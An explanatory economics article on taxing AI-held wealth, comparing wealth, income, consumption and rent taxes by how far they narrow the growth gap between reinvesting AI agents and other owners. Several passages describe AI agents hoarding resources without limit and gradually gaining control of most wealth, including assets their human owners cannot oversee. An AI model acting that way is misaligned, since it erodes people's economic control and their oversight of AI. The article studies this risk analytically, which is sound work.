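# Taxing AI-held wealth to slow its compounding

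## Why might AI agents that reinvest everything come to own most wealth?

Taxing AI-held wealth is a proposal to keep artificial intelligence systems from gaining control of most of an economy's wealth. AI-held wealth means assets whose use and reinvestment an AI system decides, whether the legal owner is a person, a company, a trust or, hypothetically, the AI itself. AI systems could gain that control without theft or violence. People spend a good part of what their assets earn, while an AI agent (a system that pursues goals over many steps without a person directing each one) might spend almost nothing and put the rest into more machines, computing power and shares. Over enough years, the agent's wealth would then exceed theirs.

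### Growth rates and shares

Wealth compounds when its owner reinvests the income from it, because the next year's income then comes from a larger stock. Each year, wealth grows by the return (r) times the reinvestment rate (s). The return is the yearly income from an asset, after depreciation, as a share of its value. The reinvestment rate is the share of after-tax investment income that the owner puts back into assets instead of consuming it or giving it away. If an owner earns 20% and reinvests everything, their wealth grows by 20% a year. If they spend 85% of that income, it grows by only 3%, so spending habits alone can make a large difference to growth.

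Suppose AI agents start with 1% of all wealth, earn 20% a year on it and reinvest everything, while all other wealth grows by 3% a year. The ratio of AI-held to other wealth then grows by a factor of 1.20/1.03, or about 1.165, each year. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so it has to multiply by 99 before AI agents hold half of all wealth, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1.20/1.03), or about 30 years.

| Year | AI-held share of all wealth | Other wealth (start = 100) |
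|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 4% | 134 |
| 20 | 18% | 181 |
| 30 | 50% | 243 |
| 40 | 82% | 326 |
| 50 | 95% | 438 |

The other owners never get poorer, and by year 30 they have 2.4 times what they began with. But their share of wealth shrinks, so they have less say in what the economy builds, are less able to outbid others for land or companies, and probably lose some political influence. The change is also easy to miss early on, since a decade of very fast growth brings the AI-held share to only about 4%.

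The gap in growth rates affects how soon AI agents would own half of all wealth far more than their starting share does. Starting with 0.1% of wealth instead of 1% would delay that point from year 30 to year 45, but earning 5% a year instead of 20% would delay it to about year 240. This sensitivity to growth rates is the basic reason to consider a tax on compounding.

A weak point in the example is its assumption that the return stays at 20%. By year 30, total wealth would be growing at more than 11% a year. Returns usually fall as capital accumulates, so the return may well have fallen long before then.

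### Selection for owners who never have enough

AI agents that reinvest everything could come to own most wealth even if nobody designs them to hoard. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a conversation from June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in evolutionary terms that whatever grows becomes more prevalent, so competition among AI agents, or among firms run by them, should favour those that save most and have no limit to their demand for resources. In the example above, no owner changes habits, yet the reinvestment rate of the whole economy climbs towards that of the AI systems because they hold a larger share of the wealth each year. This would happen even if there were only a handful of such owners at the start.

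Most human fortunes eventually stop compounding. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, said in the same conversation that some people have always wanted to accumulate wealth without limit, but that their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. An AI system has no household to support and no natural lifespan, and it may always have a use for more wealth. Trammell compared two equally rich people, one who soon has all the machine-made goods he wants and another who would like to explore the universe. The second has reason to save more, and in the long run has most of the wealth.

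Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He argued that rich people pursue wealth largely to win their peers' respect, and that once they have it they buy things or build libraries. He also expected that returns would fall once people had all they wanted of what capital can produce, and that the rich would then invest less and consume more.

The argument from status describes typical owners, but selection favors unusual ones. Imas granted that someone who valued accumulation for its own sake would behave as Patel predicted, and he did not answer the suggestion that a few such owners might be enough to end up with most wealth. His point about returns is a stronger objection because it applies to every investor, however single-minded. Trammell added that if one robot could become a hundred in a year while the price of robots collapsed, the number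 of robots in a fortune would rise sharply, but its purchasing power might not. The 20% in the example therefore has to mean growth in value, since a count of machines would exaggerate it.

Selection also requires a population of AI agents that accumulate wealth independently, which won't exist if people give AI systems narrow tasks and collect the profits themselves. The blogger Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, sees little direct economic incentive to build agents with long-term goals of their own. He expects such agents to arise by mistake, through hostile people, or through small commercial steps that each hand over a little more autonomy.

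### Two ways to be outcompeted

The idea of using a tax to counter this kind of competition is more than twenty years old. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) asked whether evolution among technologically advanced beings would preserve anything that people value. He described two scenarios involving uploads, human minds running as software. In the first, uploads pay specialised modules to do more and more of their thinking, even running their personal lives, until a rich and busy economy contains no one conscious. In the second, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery, because love, art and games are not profitable.

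Bostrom contrasted "eudaemonic" agents, which keep consciousness and unprofitable interests, with fitness-maximisers, which put everything into getting more resources and making more of themselves. Humans today do not maximise their offspring because they want other things, and they also reproduce slowly. Software could copy itself almost instantly, and Bostrom saw no reason to assume that agents with unprofitable interests would keep up.

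Eudaemonic agents could then be outcompeted in two ways. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept shrinking, as happens to the other owners in the 30-year example. Bostrom called this second outcome a disaster too, because the fitness-maximisers would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. He later allowed that such agents could be a net benefit if they added enough to the total while reducing the eudaemonic fraction of it, and he gave property-owning robots without feelings as a possible case. By that standard, a falling share does no harm in itself, and whether the outcome is good depends on whether the people concerned end up with more than they would otherwise have had and can keep it.

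Bostrom first considered preventing fitness-maximisers from arising, but rejected the idea because some living people would already choose growth over leisure if they could copy themselves, and learning or enhancement would keep producing more of them. He turned instead to changing incentives. Banning the outsourcing of thought would sacrifice real productivity, so he preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, with the tax high enough for those minds to keep thriving.

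He raised the objection that owners could be left to choose their own balance between investing and consuming, since nobody today sees a special need to tax investment to encourage consumption. He answered that powerful fitness-maximisers might steal from the rest or bend the laws, that the values of the eudaemonic population could drift over time, and that the survival of a way of life is a public good, which each person is tempted to leave others to provide.

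The tax would also need an authority with no outside rivals. A country that penalised its most productive agents would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would carry on between countries. Bostrom argued that only a "singleton" could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which might be a world government, a stable alliance or something looser. With no rivals, it could keep separate tax codes for the two types of agent.

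Bostrom did not claim his dark scenarios were the likely ones, and he warned that a singleton might turn into a permanent tyranny. He thought the long run could arrive quickly among beings that copy themselves, since a population of uploads might double in days or less. But he did not estimate how much faster the wealth of fitness-maximisers would grow than everyone else's, so a group of countries cannot use his argument to work out how much extra time a less-than-global tax would give them.

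### When accumulation stops correcting itself

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, gives a much-debated answer to whether the return on capital would hold up. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that fortunes concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed labour to work with. A third hammer, for example, adds little for someone with two hands. When the rich accumulate capital, each unit therefore earns less and wages rise, so the process limits itself. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

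In the example, the 20% return on AI-held wealth would fall as that wealth grew, so the growth gap would narrow even without a tax.

Trammell and Patel expect the correction to fail under full automation, by which they mean that capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Robots that need no human workers stay useful as they multiply, so the return on capital holds up and the share of income going to capital owners approaches 100%.

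Even then, inequality would settle at some very high level rather than grow forever if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to differ, because the rich have tended to save more and large investors can get into private companies that small ones cannot. Unless strong redistribution, wars or spendthrift heirs break up fortunes, nearly everything eventually belongs to those who began richest and saved most. This also requires them to take risks in the way that maximises long-run growth, and to be able to bind themselves and their heirs to that saving and investment plan.

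These accumulators are mostly human. Trammell and Patel describe heirs, family trusts and charitable foundations, with AI systems as investment advisers or as entrepreneurs that somebody owns. The blogger thezvi replied to the essay in *Dos Capital*, accepting that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputing the premises, including several that Trammell and Patel left unstated: that humans remain the main holders of capital, that they invest sensibly when machines outthink them, and that the law protects property claims of any size. If AI systems may own capital, thezvi argued, they will end up controlling all of it, because the best returns will go to the systems instructed to seek them.

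Beren described how AI agents could come to own most wealth even if humans own everything at the start. Unless the human owners capture all the value that AI agents create, some of it leaks to the agents, who invest it. With a leak of 1% in each round of growth, the human share halves in 69 rounds. Beren did not say how long a round lasts, and the calculation assumes that nothing flows back to humans, so it shows the direction of the change but not its timing. He compared the human owners to the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, and lost its dominance within one or two centuries as new kinds of capital overtook land.

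His second point bears more directly on AI-held wealth as defined here. Shareholders know less about a company than its managers do and have limited control over it, and he expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems. Humans could then legally own their assets without controlling them. Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They expect rich families to make more use of trusts that forbid quick spending, and they note that AI agents may be easier than people to commit to a fixed policy. If an AI manager reinvests all of a trust's income for a distant descendant, the trust is AI-held wealth even though its beneficiary is human, and it compounds like any other AI-held wealth.

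### What a tax might be for

Proposals to tax AI or its owners have different purposes, and a tax can serve one of them well while doing little for the others.

The usual purpose of taxing AI is to raise revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how governments could fund themselves once wages no longer make up most of the tax base. They set aside the use of taxes to steer behaviour, though they later consider AI systems that absorb resources for their own purposes.

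Trammell and Patel instead want to limit concentrated ownership. They would rather redistribute capital than only the income from it, because the power that comes with capital belongs to whoever owns it.

The most important purpose of taxing AI-held wealth is to slow its growth. Such a tax should be judged by how much it narrows the gap between the growth rates of AI-held wealth and other wealth. The key figure is the break-even rate, the tax rate at which AI-held wealth grows no faster than other wealth, so its share stops rising.

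A government could raise a great deal of money by taking half of all AI-held wealth in the first year of the example. This would delay the halfway point by about four and a half years but leave later growth rates unchanged. If the government instead gave every citizen an equal number of shares in an AI-run company, ownership would be widely spread, but the company's assets would still compound at 20% if its AI managers kept reinvesting everything. A law that forced the company to pay out most of its profits would slow its growth without raising government revenue.

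The main instruments are these:

- A wealth tax (rate w) takes a yearly percentage of the value of net assets, whatever they earned.
- A capital income tax (rate k) takes a percentage of what assets earn, in the form of profits, interest, dividends or capital gains.
- A consumption tax takes a percentage of spending, as a sales tax does.
- An inheritance tax takes a share of what passes to heirs at death, so it collects nothing from an owner that does not die.
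- A robot tax is a levy on machines that automate work.
- A compute tax is a levy on AI chips or computing time.
- A token tax is a levy on units of AI model output; a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word.
- An equity tax collects newly issued shares in a company instead of cash.

Two other measures are not strictly taxes. A payout rule legally requires spending or distributing a minimum share of assets or income each year. A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large.

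Economists also split the return into the normal return, which is the minimum an investor needs to invest at all, and rent, which is anything above that. If a data centre has to earn 5% to be worth building and earns 20%, the other 15 percentage points are rent. Korinek and Lockwood follow the standard view that a tax on the normal return discourages investment and a tax on rent does not, and they treat the discouragement as a drawback. Someone who wants to slow the growth of AI-held wealth may see part of that discouragement as the purpose of the tax, but if the tax applied to all capital, it would slow everyone else's saving too.

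## Which taxes narrow a growth gap, and which leave it unchanged?

Two taxes can raise the same revenue this year but have very different effects on who owns most wealth in thirty years, because that depends on the growth gap between AI-held wealth and all other wealth. Some taxes narrow this gap, while others slow the growth of both equally or don't apply to the faster-growing one.

### The growth rate of taxed wealth

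Untaxed wealth grows each year by the return (r) times the reinvestment rate (s). A capital income tax (k) shrinks the income that the owner can reinvest, and a wealth tax (w) takes a slice of the assets themselves. Taxed wealth therefore grows at the rate

g = s r (1 − k) − w

In the 30-year example, AI agents earn 20% and reinvest all of it, while other wealth grows by 3%, so the gap is 17 percentage points. The other owners might reach 3% by earning 5% and reinvesting 60% of it, or by earning 20% and reinvesting only 15%.

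A 2% wealth tax on everyone lowers the growth rate of AI-held wealth from 20% to 18% and that of other wealth from 3% to 1%, so the gap stays at 17 points. A 50% capital income tax on everyone lowers the rates to 10% and 1.5%, which halves the gap to 8.5 points. A flat capital income tax below 100% can't close the gap, because it always leaves some fraction of the 17 points. To close it, a tax has to apply higher rates to larger or faster-growing holdings.

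| Tax | AI-held wealth grows by | Other wealth grows by | Gap (points) | AI agents hold half in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3% | 17 | 30 |
| 2% wealth tax on everyone | 18% | 1% | 17 | 30 |
| 2% wealth tax on AI-held wealth only | 18% | 3% | 15 | 34 |
| 50% capital income tax on everyone | 10% | 1.5% | 8.5 | 57 |
| 50% capital income tax on AI-held wealth only | 10% | 3% | 7 | 70 |

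The formula's result for the flat wealth tax assumes that people keep spending as before and pay the whole tax out of savings. If they treated the tax as a loss of income and cut their spending too, the tax would slow their growth less. For owners who earn 5%, pay 2% in wealth tax and reinvest 60% of what is left, wealth would grow by 1.8%, and the gap would narrow slightly, to 16.2 points.

The result for the capital income tax assumes that the tax applies to all income as it arises, but most countries tax a capital gain only when the owner sells. An AI agent that held rising shares and never sold them would owe no tax on the gain, so its effective k could be far below the official rate.

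The formula also leaves out how the government uses the revenue. Suppose AI agents and everyone else hold equal wealth, and a 50% tax on the agents' income raises an amount each year equal to 10% of everyone else's wealth. If the government gave this money to the public and people saved 15% of it, their wealth would grow by an extra 1.5 percentage points a year. This would narrow the growth gap, but only if people saved some of the money.

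Many of the taxes now under discussion work through r instead. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys proposals that include levies on AI services and on electricity use. It reports that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax raises the cost of running AI systems, but it slows compounding only to the extent that owners cannot pass the cost on to customers.

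### Why a wealth tax favours owners with high returns

If everyone earns the same return r, a wealth tax at rate w and a capital income tax at rate k collect the same amount when w = rk. At a 20% return, a 5% wealth tax and a 25% capital income tax both take 5 from every 100 of wealth. But if an owner earns only 5%, the capital income tax takes 1.25 and the wealth tax still takes 5, which is the owner's entire return.

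*Use It or Lose It* (Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues, 2023) begins with two brothers who each have $100 million. One earns nothing on it, the other earns 20%, and the government needs to raise $5 million. A 25% capital income tax would take it all from the successful brother, cutting his return to 15%. A 2.5% wealth tax would take $2.5 million from each brother, leaving them with returns of −2.5% and 17.5%. The capital income tax therefore narrows the gap between their returns from 20 percentage points to 15, while the wealth tax leaves it at 20.

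The economists see this as an advantage of wealth taxes, because capital gradually shifts from owners who use it poorly to owners who use it well, and the economy produces more from the same amount of capital.

To measure the effect, they simulated an economy and matched it to US data. People in it work, save and leave bequests, and some run businesses that differ widely in productivity. Entrepreneurs can borrow only a limited amount against their wealth, so capital does not flow freely to the most productive businesses and some owners earn high returns for years.

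Guvenen and colleagues then replaced the economy's 25% capital income tax with a 1.19% wealth tax that raised the same revenue. In the long run, output was 9.2% higher and wages 8% higher. The average newborn gained the equivalent of about 7% more consumption. But the richest 1% held 43% of all wealth, up from 36%.

When the economists let the government choose its labour tax as well, the best wealth tax was about 3%. The best capital income tax was a 13.6% subsidy, because the owners with the most capital income are also the most productive. In the 20% and 3% example, a subsidy at that rate would widen the gap from 17 points to about 19.

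A government that wanted to slow the growth of AI-held wealth would have reason to prefer a capital income tax to the equal-revenue wealth tax that the model recommends. If AI agents earn the highest returns, switching to the wealth tax moves part of the tax burden from them to everyone else. Most people still gain from the switch in the model, but largely because wages rise, and the model assumes that labour receives 60% of output. Under the full automation that Trammell and Patel describe, the gain from higher wages would mostly disappear, but wealth would still become more concentrated.

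The model also contains forces that break up fortunes, and these may be weaker for AI agents. The most able entrepreneurs start with a productivity boost. Each year they have a 5% chance of losing the boost and a 3% chance of losing their productivity altogether. Their children inherit very little of their ability. Guvenen and colleagues acknowledge that the successful brother would eventually own everything if the difference in returns were permanent, but they say real business fortunes change too much for that. An AI agent has no children to inherit its wealth without its ability. Newer systems might still overtake it, and how often they did so would matter a great deal, but the wealth might just pass from one AI system to another.

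The economists warn against applying their results directly to current proposals for taxing billionaires. They study a broad wealth tax that replaces a capital income tax, while most proposals would add a wealth tax on the richest people. The tax they study also applies to the book value of assets, which is based on what the assets cost. Market value includes expected profits, so a tax on it would fall harder on high-return owners. This weakens the efficiency gain, but the tax would do more to slow the growth of those owners' wealth.

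### Taxes on spending

An AI agent that reinvests all its income pays no consumption tax, however rich it becomes. The tax might even widen the growth gap between the agent and people. Suppose the agent and a person both earn 20% on their wealth, and the person, who has 100, spends 17 of the 20 they earn and saves 3. If a 10% sales tax is introduced and the person still spends 17, they buy less but save the same amount. If they buy as much as before, they spend 18.7 and save only 1.3, so the gap grows from 17 points to 18.7.

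A constant consumption tax does not narrow a growth gap, though economists often recommend consumption taxes for an economy with little work left to tax. Korinek and Lockwood show that such a tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. Like any one-time levy, it does not change later growth rates. Its main advantage over taxing capital income is that it does not discourage saving.

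In a model of an economy without labour, a government could bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it liked by setting a very high consumption tax and sharing the revenue equally, while leaving capital income untaxed. The owners of capital would still choose what to invest in, and their assets would compound at the full rate. A government might reasonably accept this if it cared only about living standards, but the policy would do little to address the worry that AI systems will end up directing most of the economy.

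Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to fail if AI systems absorb more and more resources without any human consuming them. At that stage, they would tax AI capital directly. A government could also try to count an agent's own projects as consumption. For example, an agent that ran an enormous calculation out of curiosity would be consuming computing time, just as a person consumes a holiday. But tax officials would have to distinguish curiosity from commercial research, and the agent would have an incentive to describe its project as commercial.

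### How full expensing spares a growing firm

A tax on profits seems better at slowing compounding, but a common rule called full expensing can make it close to a consumption tax. The rule lets a firm deduct the whole cost of an investment from taxable profit in the year it makes the investment.

Suppose an AI-run firm has 100 of capital, earns 20 and spends all of it on new machines. Under full expensing, it deducts the 20 from its taxable profit, so it pays no tax and grows by 20%. Without expensing, a 25% tax takes 5, so the firm can buy only 15 of machines and grows by 15%. After 30 years at these rates, the firm would have about 237 times its original capital with expensing and 66 times without it.

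Expensing lets a firm deduct the full cost of a machine immediately, while ordinary tax rules spread the deduction over several years, so expensing postpones tax instead of cancelling it. A firm that stopped growing would soon owe tax, because it would have few new purchases to deduct from its profits. But a firm that keeps reinvesting everything it earns can postpone the tax indefinitely, because its taxable profit, earnings minus investment, is always zero. In effect, the firm pays tax only on what its owners take out.

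Expensing usually covers equipment and sometimes research, but not shares or land. An AI agent that used its profits to buy other companies would still owe tax on those profits, so expensing favours growth by building over growth by acquisition.

### What large AI companies pay in the United States

The United States now allows full expensing for most business equipment, which ordinarily includes servers and chips. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 4, 2025, made a 100% first-year deduction permanent for qualifying property that firms acquire after January 19, 2025 (IRS, 2026). Under the previous law, the first-year deduction had fallen to 40% for 2025 and was due to end in 2027.

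The same law changed the tax treatment of research, one of an AI developer's main investments. From 2022, firms had to spread the cost of domestic research over five years. The US National Science Foundation's *Section 174 updates* explains that they can again deduct it immediately for tax years that begin after 2024. Firms must still spread the cost of research abroad over 15 years, according to the accounting firm EY (2025).

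Tax bills have fallen sharply at several companies that are investing heavily in AI. *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (Gardner, 2026) examined the annual reports of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla. Together they reported $315 billion of US profits for 2025 and paid 4.9% of it in federal income tax, though the official rate is 21%. Tesla paid nothing. Meta paid just over 3.5%, its lowest rate since it went public in 2012 (Gardner, 2026, *Meta's Federal Tax Rate Hits an All-Time Low*).

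Gardner works at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group that has since extended the count. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) puts the 2025 tax breaks at $18.7 billion for Microsoft, $18.4 billion for Alphabet, $17.4 billion for Amazon, $13.7 billion for Meta and $6.8 billion for Nvidia.

These figures measure the difference between what each company paid and 21% of its US profits, so they include every tax break, not just expensing. A wider group of companies gives some idea of how much expensing contributes. Gardner and Marasini (2026), in *At Least 88 Profitable U.S. Corporations Paid Zero Federal Income Tax*, found 88 large companies that made a combined $105 billion and paid no federal income tax. Faster write-offs for investment were the most common reason and saved the group $11.4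 billion, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Find Profitable Corporations Paid Little or No Federal Income Tax*. That saving is about half of what a 21% tax on the group's profits would have raised.

The 2025 tax bills may also be unusually low. The new law lets companies deduct leftover research costs from earlier years within one or two years, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025). Once companies have deducted those costs, the rates should rise somewhat, though the permanent deductions will remain.

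People still decide what these companies reinvest, so their assets are not AI-held wealth, but a US company run by AI would be subject to the same rules. If it earned 20% a year and reinvested everything, it would grow by 19% a year under a 4.9% tax and by 15.8% under the full 21% tax. Ending expensing for such companies would therefore slow their growth noticeably without any new tax. There is some political interest in doing so. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center, reports that Senator Ron Wyden has proposed limiting tax benefits for new data centres.

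### Taxes on rent

Many economists would defend expensing because it is part of the standard design for a tax on rent, the return above the normal one. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a profits tax with full expensing and no deduction for interest would in theory fall only on rent and leave the normal return untaxed.

Suppose a machine costs 100 and the tax rate is 25%. Deducting the full cost saves the owner 25 in tax, so the machine costs them 75. If it earns a normal return of 5, they keep 3.75 after tax, which is still 5% of the 75 they put in. The government has in effect paid for a quarter of the machine and receives a quarter of the income, so the tax gives the owner no reason to invest less.

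The same calculation shows why this tax may do little to slow growth. If the machine earns 20, the owner keeps 15, which is still 20% of 75. An agent with enough other projects that earn 20% can invest the saved 25 in them and keep growing at the full rate. The tax slows the agent only when such projects run out and it has to invest the savings at a lower return.

A government could instead tax rent directly each year, by exempting a 5% return and taxing everything above it. This would narrow the gap much more. A 50% tax on rent would cut the AI agents' growth from 20% to 12.5%, and a 100% tax would cut it to 5%. Other owners who earned 5% would owe nothing and would still grow by 3%. The gap would shrink to 9.5 points under the 50% tax and 2 points under the 100% tax.

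In practice, it is hard to tell rent from other income. Korinek and Lockwood note that a high return may compensate for the risk of losing everything, and that a fair tax would have to give as much relief for losses as it took from gains. Gordon and Patel add that windfall profits are hard to capture in today's tax system and that any real revenue may be years away.

Even a perfect tax on rent would leave AI agents with the normal return of 5%. If they reinvested all of it while other owners reinvested 60%, their wealth would still grow 2 points faster. Competition might bring their return down to 5% without any tax, leaving no rent to tax, but their share of wealth would keep rising because they would still save more than everyone else.

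## How high would the rate have to be?

In the 30-year example, AI agents earn 20% a year on their wealth, and other wealth grows by 3%. To stop the agents' share of total wealth from rising, a yearly wealth tax would have to take 17% of their wealth, or a capital income tax would have to take 85% of what they earn. Both rates depend heavily on the return, which nobody can predict well.

### Break-even rates

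With full reinvestment, AI-held wealth grows at r(1 − k) − w, where r is the pre-tax rate of return, k is the capital income tax rate and w is the wealth tax rate. Used alone, a wealth tax would slow this growth to 3% at a rate of r minus 3 percentage points, and a capital income tax would do so at a rate of 1 − 3%/r. The tax in the table applies only to AI-held wealth.

| Return on AI-held wealth | Wealth tax on opening wealth | Wealth tax on year-end wealth | Capital income tax |
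|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 1.9% | 40% |
| 10% | 7% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 20% | 17% | 14.2% | 85% |
| 50% | 47% | 31.3% | 94% |
| 100% | 97% | 48.5% | 97% |

The two wealth tax columns describe the same payment. An agent that opens the year with 100 and earns 20 has to hand over 17, which is 17% of the 100 it started with or 14.2% of the 120 it has at the end. The difference matters when comparing proposals, because some apply the rate to the opening amount and others to the closing amount.

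At a return of 5%, a 2% wealth tax is enough. At high returns, the wealth tax rate has to rise almost one for one with the return. The required capital income tax rate rises much less, from 85% at a return of 20% to 97% at a return of 100%.

A wrong forecast therefore matters less under the capital income tax. Suppose a government expects a return of 20% and the agents actually earn 50%. With a 17% wealth tax, their wealth would still grow by 33% a year, and starting from 1% they would hold half of all wealth after 18 years. With an 85% capital income tax, it would grow by 7.5% a year, and reaching half would take more than a century. If the agents earned only 10%, their wealth would shrink by 7% a year under the wealth tax but grow by 1.5% under the income tax. The income tax has this advantage only if it taxes capital gains as they arise.

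The table also assumes that other wealth grows by 3% however well AI agents do. That fits a world in which most people own houses and savings accounts and can't buy into the AI economy. If everyone could earn the same return, the break-even capital income tax rate would equal the share of income that the other owners spend. It would be 85% if they spent 85% of their income and 50% if they spent half, whether the return was 10% or 100%. Getting people to save more and giving them access to the best investments would therefore lower the break-even rate.

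### What lower rates would achieve

Most proposed wealth taxes have single-digit rates. The economist Gabriel Zucman has proposed a 2% minimum tax on billionaires, a version of which France's parliament rejected in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a yearly 2.5% tax on large companies, payable in shares. For the 2020 US presidential election, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a wealth tax with a top rate of 3%, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a top rate of 8%. Sanders now proposes a 5% tax on billionaires. Zucman and the economist Emmanuel Saez have also studied what they call a radical wealth tax, of 10% on wealth above $1 billion.

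The rates of these taxes give a sense of scale, though none of the taxes was designed to slow AI agents. The next table applies each rate to all AI-held wealth, with no exemption, in the 30-year example.

| Yearly tax on AI-held wealth | Proposal with this top rate | Return at which it breaks even | AI agents hold half in year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3% | 30 |
| 2% | Minimum tax on billionaires | 5% | 34 |
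| 2.5% | Altman's levy | 5.5% | 35 |
| 3% | Warren | 6% | 36 |
| 5% | Sanders's current plan | 8% | 42 |
| 8% | Sanders's earlier plan | 11% | 55 |
| 10% | Radical wealth tax | 13% | 70 |
| 15% | | 18% | 239 |

A 2% tax delays the halfway point by about four years. Raising the rate from 8% to 10% adds 15 years, and raising it from 10% to 15% adds about 170. Most of the benefit comes close to the break-even rate, so a government that could manage only half that rate would get much less than half the effect. A small tax might still be worth having because it would create the registers and valuations that a larger one would need.

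Even at the break-even rate, AI agents keep the share of wealth they already have. A government that introduced the 17% tax in year 20 of the example would freeze their share at about 18%, and one that waited until year 30 would freeze it at about half. Reducing the share from half to 18% over the following twenty years would require a tax of about 25%.

### Progressive rates and a ceiling

Unlike a flat tax, a progressive tax can stop a fortune at a certain size. Suppose the owner pays nothing on holdings up to a threshold T and a marginal rate m on everything above it. T rises 3% a year, the same rate as other wealth.

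A holding just above T pays almost nothing as a percentage of its total value. As it grows, more of it lies above the threshold, and its average tax rate climbs towards m. The holding stops gaining share once the average rate equals the growth gap. For a holding of size W the average rate is m(1 − T/W), so the ceiling is

W = T × m / (m − gap)

With a gap of 17 points and a marginal rate of 25%, the ceiling is 25/8 (about 3.1) times T. If T is $1 billion, an AI agent could build up $3.1 billion (rising by 3% a year) and would then grow no faster than everyone else. A marginal rate of 20% puts the ceiling at 6.7 times T, and a rate of 18% puts it at 18 times T. At 17% or less there is no ceiling, because the average rate never quite reaches the gap. The agent's share would grow more and more slowly as its average rate rose, but it would never stop growing.

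The tax also works faster the further the marginal rate is above the gap. At a marginal rate of 25%, a holding moves halfway to its ceiling in about nine years, so one that began at ten times T would have fallen to about 6.5 times T by then. At 18%, moving halfway would take about 70 years.

A progressive schedule has two weaknesses as a way to slow compounding. The ceiling disappears if the growth gap rises above the marginal rate, so a 25% rate that caps holdings at a 20% return does not cap them at a 30% return. The ceiling also applies to each holder separately. If T were 0.1% of all wealth, the 25% rate would stop each agent at about 0.3%, but 160 agents at the ceiling would own half of all wealth. Software is easy to copy, so a progressive tax on AI-held wealth would need rules for combining the holdings of related agents.

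### Wealth taxes and the largest American fortunes

Human billionaires offer a partial test of these calculations, because their wealth has grown faster than everyone else's for decades. Saez and Zucman (2020) used *Forbes* magazine's yearly lists of the 400 richest Americans to estimate what would have happened if the United States had taxed large fortunes since 1982. They reduced each person's actual wealth over time by the tax for every year that person would have owed it. A fortune that pays an average rate τ for t years ends up at (1 − τ)^t of its actual size.

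They tested Warren's plan, Sanders's earlier plan and the radical tax, and adjusted the thresholds for past years to reflect the growth of average family wealth.

| | Actual, 2018 | Warren (top rate 3%) | Sanders (top rate 8%) | Radical (top rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos | $160bn | $87bn | $43bn | $24bn |
| Bill Gates | $97bn | $36bn | $10bn | $4bn |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $61bn | $44bn | $29bn | $21bn |
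| Richest 15 together | $943bn | $434bn | $196bn | $111bn |
| Share of US wealth held by the top 400 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Even under Warren's tax, the *Forbes* 400's share of US wealth would have more than doubled from its 1982 level of 0.9%. Saez and Zucman estimate that the group's wealth grew about 4.5 percentage points a year faster than average wealth. Warren's top rate is lower than that, so it would have slowed the rise in their share without stopping it.

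The radical tax comes close to holding the share at its 1982 level, but it takes an average of about 7.2% of the group's wealth a year, well above the 4.5-point gap. Newcomers probably explain much of the difference. The billionaires of 2018 had been on the list for only 15 years on average, so the tax would have had little time to reduce the younger fortunes. Under the radical tax, Gates keeps less than 5% of his wealth, while Zuckerberg, who became rich much later, keeps about a third of his. If new AI companies went from nothing to enormous valuations within a few years, a yearly tax on existing wealth would also have little time to reduce those fortunes.

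The simulation assumes that nobody evades the tax, that it does not change the return on the fortunes, and that billionaires cut their spending and giving only in proportion to their wealth. The last assumption is more realistic for AI agents than for people, because an agent that already reinvests everything has no spending to cut, while a billionaire might give less away to keep control of a company.

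Saez and Zucman also calculated that the rate that raises the most money in the long run is 1/(1 + n), where n is the average number of years the fortunes have been taxed. If n is 15, the rate is 6.25%. It falls as fortunes get older, because each year of tax leaves less to tax in the next. If the same AI agents stayed at the top for 50 years, the rate that raised the most money would be about 2%, while the break-even rate would still equal the growth gap. A finance ministry that cared mainly about revenue would then set the tax much too low to slow the compounding effectively.

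They give policymakers a rule of thumb. A 1% tax raises revenue indefinitely but hardly spreads wealth out, a 2–3% tax eventually spreads it out, and a tax well above 3% spreads it out quickly but doesn't keep raising revenue. This is reasonable for a gap of 4.5 points, but for a gap of 17 points all of these rates count as low.

In a March 2026 letter supporting Sanders's 5% tax, Saez and Zucman (2026) calculated that the wealth of the richest Americans had grown by 6.5% a year after inflation since 1982, while average family income had grown by 1.2%. They conclude that the tax would close this gap. The gap is 5.3 points, so a full 5% would nearly close it, but they also assume that billionaires avoid 10% of the tax, which cuts the effective rate to 4.5%. They estimate that if the tax had been in place since 1980, the ten richest Americans would have had $888 billion at the end of 2025 instead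 of $2,562 billion.

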